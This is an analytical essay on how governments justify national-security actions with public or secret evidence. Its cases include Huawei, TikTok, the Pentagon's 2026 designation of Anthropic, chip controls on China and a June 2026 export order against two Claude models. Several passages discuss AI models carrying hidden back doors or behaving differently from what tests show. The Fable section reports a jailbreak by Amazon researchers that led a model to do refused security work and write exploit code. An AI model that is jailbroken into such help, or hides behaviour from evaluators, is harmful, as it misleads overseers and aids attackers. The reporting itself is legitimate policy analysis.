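These findings neither confirm nor refute O'Brien's claim. Poor code gives any skilled attacker a way in, including one with no connection to Huawei or China, and a carefully made back door can look like a programmer's mistake. For a telephone company deciding what to buy, the findings were still more useful than his statement. Huawei could dispute them or fix the defects, and it promised to spend $2 billion improving its engineering.

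Huawei challenged a 2018 U.S. law that barred federal agencies from buying its equipment, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020. He held that Congress may choose what the government buys, so he did not need to decide whether Huawei had spied on anyone.

In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks, but it reversed the decision in July. Officials explained that new American sanctions would cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and that they could not vouch for equipment built with replacements. Some critics suspected that American pressure had mattered more, but outsiders could at least examine the stated reason. The public record justified treating Huawei's equipment as risky, though it did not establish that Huawei was spying.

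### The wind farms and the right to an answer

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. They were near a Navy training range, and one was inside its restricted airspace. CFIUS, a committee of federal departments that reviews foreign investments, ordered Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The company had been able to give the committee information and answer questions, but nobody had told it what evidence the government had.

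The law barred courts from reviewing the president's findings, but in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that the government had violated Ralls's constitutional right to due process. Before taking the company's property, the government should have told Ralls what action it was considering, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, though Ralls had no right to the classified evidence.

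This right helps a company correct mistakes in the unclassified evidence, but it is of little use when everything important is classified. Anyone could guess from the turbines' location that the Navy was worried about surveillance, but the public still cannot judge whether these turbines were more dangerous than other foreign-made turbines already standing nearby. The government gave Ralls its unclassified evidence after the ruling, and in 2015 the two sides settled, with Ralls selling the projects.

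### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok or face a ban on the app the following January. The House committee handling the bill had voted 50–0 for it after a classified briefing. TikTok sued, and the government filed large parts of its evidence in secret. TikTok's lawyers could read only the public versions, which had whole pages blacked out. They asked the D.C. Circuit to reject the secret material or appoint an independent expert to examine it.

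The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 on the public record alone. The Supreme Court also upheld it, on 17 January 2025, and said it had not relied on the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered that evidence, because secret evidence denies the other side the chance to show that it is untrue.

The justices relied mainly on facts that TikTok did not seriously dispute. The app had about 170 million American users and collected extensive data on them, including their contacts if they allowed it. ByteDance was subject to Chinese laws that require companies to help the state's intelligence services. ByteDance admitted in 2022 that its employees had improperly obtained data on journalists. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But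 the Court could uphold the law because of data collection alone, and it gave weight to Congress's prediction that China might use its access later.

The public record was sufficient because the case concerned what China could do with TikTok. Proving that China was already using the app to spy might well have required the secret files. The ruling also leaves open whether members of Congress would have voted for the law on the public evidence alone, and voters cannot know what the classified briefing added. President Trump, who had access to the same intelligence, postponed enforcement for a year while he arranged a sale.

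### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, acted against the American AI company Anthropic using powers meant to protect military supply chains. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

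That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to drop those too. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including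 those unrelated to their military work.

The government set out its entire rationale in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both announcements. Its author, Emil Michael, was the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. He thought the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter announcing the formal designation, and Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic saw the memo only after it sued.

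Once Anthropic knew the government's reasons, it could answer them. It told the court that a deployed Claude model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden change that tests would miss. This is a reasonable worry about any AI model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other developers', so its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

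On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. Citing *Ralls*, she found that notice and a chance to respond were necessary because the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and only the D.C. Circuit could review that designation. The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording of the two laws.

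| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (California district court) | Designation lawful, 2–1 (D.C. Circuit) |
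| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. They also accepted that the urgency allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear the company's objections later. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The law firm, which criticises the ruling, adds that the court relied partly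 on instances of Claude refusing government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The National Law Review article gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Almost every supplier meets a definition this broad, so evidence about a particular supplier hardly matters.

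On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse's reason was that the court had reversed three major rulings favouring the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude.

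The hidden evidence in this case was a short memo, and the government could not support its main technical claim. The D.C. Circuit needed little more than Anthropic's own account of its restrictions, which was public from the start, to rule against the company. Publishing the memo before the designation would have removed the false claim about deployed models but left open whether the Pentagon may blacklist a supplier for insisting on restrictions.

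### How far judges should defer

Judicial deference means that a court accepts the government's judgement on a question unless there is a strong reason to reject it. Judges see one case at a time and have little training in weapons or intelligence, while officials follow the whole threat and are held responsible if they miss something. Courts also work slowly, and proof of a future attack may not be available until the attack happens. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

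Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in non-military work. Lin's ruling allowed the Pentagon to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

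The main objection to deference is that it assumes officials have used the expertise that justifies it. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before a designation under section 3252. The only analysis behind this designation came from the official on the other side of the contract negotiations, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had conceded procedural errors. Judges cannot tell a careful assessment from a hurried one without examining it, and officials who don't expect them to examine it have less reason to be careful. Voters cannot provide that check if the reasons are secret. The problem is worse when the restriction is also private, as with the "is-informed" letters that the Commerce Department has used fairly regularly to control chip sales to China, according to Just Security's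 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Judicial deference is easier to defend for predictions than for facts that someone can check. No judge could have known whether China would one day demand TikTok's data, and the Supreme Court reasonably left that question to Congress. But sworn statements from the people who built Anthropic's model were enough to answer the engineering question of whether the company can switch it off after deployment.

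*United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court's leading case on state secrets, shows the risk of deferring to the government on facts. An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, a victim's daughter found that it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. In 2005, an appeals court refused to reopen the case, partly because even ordinary details of the aircraft might have been useful to the Soviet Union in 1953. The justices could have weighed that possibility by reading the report in private.

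## Claims about China as grounds for AI spending and chip controls

Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so judges rarely weigh the evidence for limits on selling AI chips to China. The public has to judge those limits, and the military's spending on AI, largely by what officials say about China. Officials have relied on four main claims: China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, its armed forces use AI, its companies copy American models, and smugglers supply it with restricted chips.

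### The goal for 2030

In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community stated that China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030, which is a claim about intent. Neither the written assessment nor Gabbard, who repeated the claim to the House intelligence committee, gave a likelihood. The agencies were more careful in the 2025 edition, where they judged that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to reach this goal, meaning a 95–99% chance on the official scale.

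People can believe the claim without seeing secret intelligence, because China announced the goal. In July 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The plan reads more like industrial policy than the word "displace" suggests. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, for the core AI industry and called for AI laws and ethical standards. The plan is more than nine years old, and Chinese leaders may want something different now.

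The Chinese embassy responded to the 2025 assessment by saying that the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat to maintain its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. By contrast, The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understate cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

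### Military use

Few people doubt that the Chinese military uses AI, and its purchase records are part of the evidence. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University reviewed public contracts from Chinese military units and state-owned arms makers and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The contracts showed what the military was buying, but not how well its systems worked.

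In 2026 the American agencies wrote that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars, but they did not say that China had used it that way. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis in which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research organisation, says the Chinese company DeepSeek is helping to modernise military healthcare. Such work would be some evidence that DeepSeek cooperates with the military, but very little evidence of a new weapon.

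On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with a classified annex and a public annex about the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways ordinary evaluations would miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He is right that the warning alone is little help to a buyer. If a model can pass every test and still be suspect, the committees need other evidence against it, which may be in the classified annex.

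### Copying American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies legitimately use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but American developers forbid rivals to distill theirs. In a memo signed on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that the government had information indicating "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Next Web reports that Kratsios also said the United States "has evidence" of the campaigns. Its article begins by saying that the White House had accused China of theft, although "entities principally based in China" could be private companies acting on their own.

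The most detailed public evidence came from the companies. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to legislators. Newsday reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had said a year earlier that there was "substantial evidence" of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but they also hold the account records, and outsiders would struggle to gather this evidence without them.

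It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. The two House committees found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a hearing in June that China's wider campaign of technology theft had been instrumental in its economic and military rise, as Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers and compare the results, and only the Chinese developers could easily do so.

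If the committees are right, the finding weakens one argument for a larger American AI programme, because a company that relies on copying usually trails the company it copies, and a better American model gives it something better to copy. Copying is a good reason for developers to check who their customers are. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models, and as part of a new round of technology controls. Fudan is a Chinese state university and has reasons to play down the copying, but both explanations could be true.

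### Smuggled chips

American prosecutors have the best public evidence for any of the four claims, because they have to prove their cases in court. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as their middle figure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in 2025 of China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. "Systematic" could mean that the Chinese state organises the smuggling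 or only that many traders do it for profit, and a government would need different remedies for each.

| Claim | Capability or intent | Public evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | Intent | China's 2017 plan | What its leaders now mean by leading |
| Its military uses AI | Capability | Purchase records and research | How well the systems work |
| Its companies copy American models | Mostly capability | Account records described by American developers | How much copying improved their models |
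| Smugglers bring in restricted chips | Capability | Guilty pleas and other court records | How many chips, and whether the state directs the trade |

### The "Manhattan Project" proposal

The most ambitious funding proposal based on such claims used no secret evidence. In November 2024 the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission did not name a sum, but it proposed that the government sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for them before almost all others.

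The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission presents its evidence in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter that draws on a public hearing, conversations with experts and open sources. The chapter describes China's 2017 AI plan and large Chinese investments, including up to $197.5 billion in state-led funding for semiconductors since 2014. It also found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors.

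None of this shows that China was racing to build AGI. The commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was, but the report's few mentions of AGI are all in its recommendation that the United States race to build it. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. He may still have been sincere, like the Air Force officers who overestimated how many bombers the Soviet Union would build.

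Helberg also gave Reuters an argument that doesn't depend on China's plans. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. If the first country to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, the United States might want to be first even if China had not started. But the commission's recommendation does not account for the risk that an American programme would provoke a Chinese one, or that haste would lead to an AI nobody can control.

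Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about the idea the following February and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. Congress nevertheless did not adopt the plan in its next defence act, but told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to study what adversaries were doing. In November 2025 President Trump compared the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission, a new Energy Department programme, to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, which is much less than the commission had asked for.

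### Defence and intelligence budgets

For fiscal 2026 the Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own section of the budget. About $9.4 billion of this was for aerial drones, and about $200 million was for AI and automation technology by itself. In July 2025 the department also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for a group that develops autonomous warfare, though most of that depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

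Officials have explained the increases mainly by the need for speed. In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The Cipher Brief complained that after Hegseth's strategy "the budget did not follow". Whether that is fair depends on which spending counts as AI. The total can include the full price of a drone with a little navigation software and may leave out an analyst's chatbot subscription.

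The public can see even less of the intelligence budget. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence programmes and $33.6 billion for military ones. It publishes these totals but keeps nearly all the details secret, including how much goes to AI, so taxpayers cannot compare the spending with the threat even where the threat is public.

Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected the March assessment to put pressure on the government to reconsider cuts to its research budget. It may have done so, but Congress cannot judge from a sentence about China's goal for 2030 whether $13 billion is too much or too little. Legislators would need estimates of the harm a Chinese lead would cause and of how much each extra billion would reduce that harm, and the agencies' public assessment contains neither.

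### The chip rules since 2022

The modern chip controls began in August 2022, when the Commerce Department sent private letters telling Nvidia and its competitor AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. The public found out because Nvidia had to inform its investors. Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that the Chinese military would use the chips or obtain them from other buyers.

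On 7 October the department replaced the letters with a public rule. The department said China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, design weapons of mass destruction and monitor its own citizens. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in some technologies, instead of aiming to stay a couple of generations ahead as before. This policy needs much less intelligence about China's plans, because it would apply whatever they were.

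Anyone could check which chips the rule covered. It measured processing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was

**312 × 16 = 4,992**

To be restricted, a chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a threshold the A100 just met. Nvidia soon began legally selling Chinese customers nearly identical chips that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model that made it famous. The department restricted these chips too in October 2023.

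| Date | Change | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and the machines that make them | Military, weapons and surveillance uses |
| October 2023 | No more exemption for chips with slower connections | Closing a loophole |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory for AI chips; about 140 organisations restricted | Slowing China's own chip production |
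| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on chip exports; withdrawn in May before firms had to comply | Preventing diversion through other countries; later, too much bureaucracy |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's weaker H20; sales allowed again from July | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | American jobs and revenue, with security conditions |
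| November 2026 | Limits on renting restricted chips through foreign data centres | Closing a loophole |

The government relaxed its policy on the H200 without announcing that the threat had shrunk. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, as measured under the 2022 rule, and the same administration had blocked the H20 eight months earlier. The main argument for selling was that Chinese developers who rely on American chips and software will be slower to build their own. This is a claim about how China will react to a policy, so knowing exactly what the Chinese military does with AI would not prove or disprove it.

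*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China. Without revealing secrets about sources, the records allowed outsiders to compare what the Pentagon said about these companies with the sales the Commerce Department had approved.

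The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has published evidence for and against the chip controls. In 2024 it found that they had helped push China's chip industry to develop faster. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) considered AI chips again. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commission thought China still had much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of the controls. Both findings can be true, because a control can keep a rival behind for several years while giving it a strong reason to catch up. Whether a control is wise therefore depends partly on how much those years are worth.

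Chip controls may also matter less for some uses of AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that open models, which anyone can download and run, take less computing power to use. China could therefore gain an advantage in manufacturing, where its factories produce data that competitors lack, even if the controls limit its training of new models.

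### A memo Congress could not see

In November 2026, Congress was debating tighter chip controls while the administration withheld a classified memo about Nvidia's dealings with a customer. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had drafted the memo that spring. It summarised intelligence, including intercepted communications, about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips. Intelligence agencies knew she had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security since at least spring 2025. She also knew Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Rubio wanted officials who made policy in this area to know about the possible counterintelligence risk.

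The memo went to the vice president and the Treasury and commerce secretaries, among others. Both congressional intelligence committees asked for it. On 24 November intelligence officials briefed the committees' staff for two hours but did not give them the memo, people familiar with the briefing told CBS News.

The officials said they had no indication so far that Chinese intelligence had specifically tasked the former executive with collecting information on Huang, or that she had passed on anything of significant value. There were still gaps in what they knew. China has denied that she is a spy. In October, the *New York Times* had reported that American officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence "asset", which sounds more definite than what these officials said. An asset knowingly or unknowingly serves an intelligence agency, while someone in contact with one of its officers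 may only be someone the officer is watching or questioning.

Legislators could decide whether China should have the H200 without the memo, based on what the chip can do, who had applied to buy it and how often chips are diverted. Megaspeed was already under criminal investigation for possible export violations, which it denies. On 23 November the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a public list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The memo might have helped legislators judge whether officials who knew of the concerns had handled Nvidia's requests and the Megaspeed case properly.

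In the Iraq and missile-gap cases, secrecy mainly hid evidence that a threat was smaller than the public believed. In this case, it may have hidden evidence that supported tighter controls, or evidence that the suspicions were weak. Legislators from both parties were already drafting restrictions for the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. They had to draft them knowing that a relevant document existed and that the department enforcing the current rules had read it.

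### Whether believing in a race can start one

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned policymakers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 to be wary of claims about new arms races. They pointed to cases in which the United States had raced against a rival that was hardly competing, including the German bomb and the missile gap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, made a similar argument about AI in 2025. He found little public evidence that China's government was pursuing superintelligence for a decisive strategic advantage, and thought American talk of such a race could lead China to start racing.

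If American officials say that China is racing and respond with more money and tighter chip controls, Chinese officials could conclude from these measures that the United States wants to dominate them, and spend more on chips and AI. American analysts could then report that spending as proof that China was racing all along. The American agencies accept at least part of this. They wrote in their March assessment that the leading American position in AI "is driving other global powers" to build competing industries.

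American policy can also make the evidence harder to read. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a national programme to build AGI, and then sees it spend heavily on chip factories. With such a programme, the analyst would expect to see this spending 90% of the time. Without a programme or any American controls, the chance might be 30%, and the spending would raise the estimate from 20% to 43%:

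(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 43%

But once the United States has cut off China's access to its best chips, China has a strong reason to make its own whether or not it wants AGI. If that raises the chance of such spending without an AGI programme from 30% to 80%, the same spending should move the estimated probability of a programme only to about 22%. These figures are invented, but they correctly show that Chinese chip factories became weaker evidence of an AGI programme after 2022. The factories still increased what China could do if it started one.

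People who favour strong American action can reply that public evidence of China's capability and ambition is already strong, even without classified files. China said in 2017 that it wanted to lead in AI, and it has since spent enormous sums. Its best open models trail the leading American systems by three to seven months, according to estimates collected by The Cipher Brief. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' questions to different AI models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. These models can cost as little as a thirtieth as much to use. A government that waited for proof of an AGI programme might also find out too late, as American analysts did with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

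This reply is convincing about competition. China is a capable rival, its military wants advanced chips, and the United States can reasonably refuse to sell them without proving anything about AGI. The reply is much less convincing as a case for a crash programme. Customers choosing a Chinese model because it is cheap is evidence of commercial competition, and American companies could respond by offering cheaper open models of their own, which would be unlikely to alarm the Chinese government.

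Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also has a weakness, because a government can publish modest plans while keeping others secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. An AGI project would probably be harder to hide than a laboratory, since it would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many thousands of chips. Satellite images could show the buildings, but not whether the computers inside were training a shopping assistant or a system meant to outthink every human, and the methods for both might be much the same.

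## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to stop foreigners from using two finished AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The same body of law limits the chips foreign companies can buy to build AI. The department published no evidence. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials, and people who read or heard about a report by Amazon's researchers.

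### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards were supposed to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

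Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable to do security work it was meant to refuse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

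At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, while keeping its other models available.

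Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, which had lasted eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

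### The legal basis

The order was an is-informed letter, the same kind of private notice that Nvidia and AMD received about their chips in 2022. The Commerce Department can take months to write a public rule and collect comments on it, but a letter takes effect immediately. Just Security explains that these letters usually concern dealings with particular foreign customers and often come before a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

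Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One regulates military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is a poor basis for cutting off civilian users elsewhere, such as a British hospital, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a frontier model could plausibly qualify.

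The department also had to show that using a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic runs its models on servers it owns or rents, so a user in Paris receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But the department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

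The department could reply that access may give away part of the technology, because foreign companies can distill a model once they can use it. It could also reply that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. The second argument would justify blocking such answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including uses such as help with recipes and essays.

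Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, said the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The law applied most clearly to foreign employees who handled the weights inside Anthropic, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

### What each side claimed

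Anthropic gave its account that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science council, posted the administration's account the next day. Other officials spoke anonymously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one who blamed the company's "recklessness."

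| Question | Anthropic and sources close to it | Sacks and other officials |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak do? | Found a few minor software flaws, all previously known | Made a "cyber weapon" usable |
| Could other models do the same? | Yes, without a jailbreak | No other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos |
| What did the government tell the company? | To withdraw the models within 90 minutes; it gave no details at first and only verbal evidence later | To fix the flaw or withdraw Fable |
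| How did the company respond? | It never refused to fix anything | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused |
| Why did the government issue the order? | A misunderstanding | A reluctant last resort |

On the fourth question, the two sides may be describing the same conversation. Amodei could have argued that the flaw was minor and declined to withdraw Fable that afternoon without refusing to fix it, and an official who considered the flaw an emergency could have taken this as a refusal to fix it. The two sides also disagree about timing. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while the Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call without warning. Phone records could settle the timing without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

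In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic wrote only that Fable had identified flaws, leaving out the most worrying part of Amazon's report. On 30 June, it added in *Redeploying Fable 5* that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns had already said that the concerns centred on this ability, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

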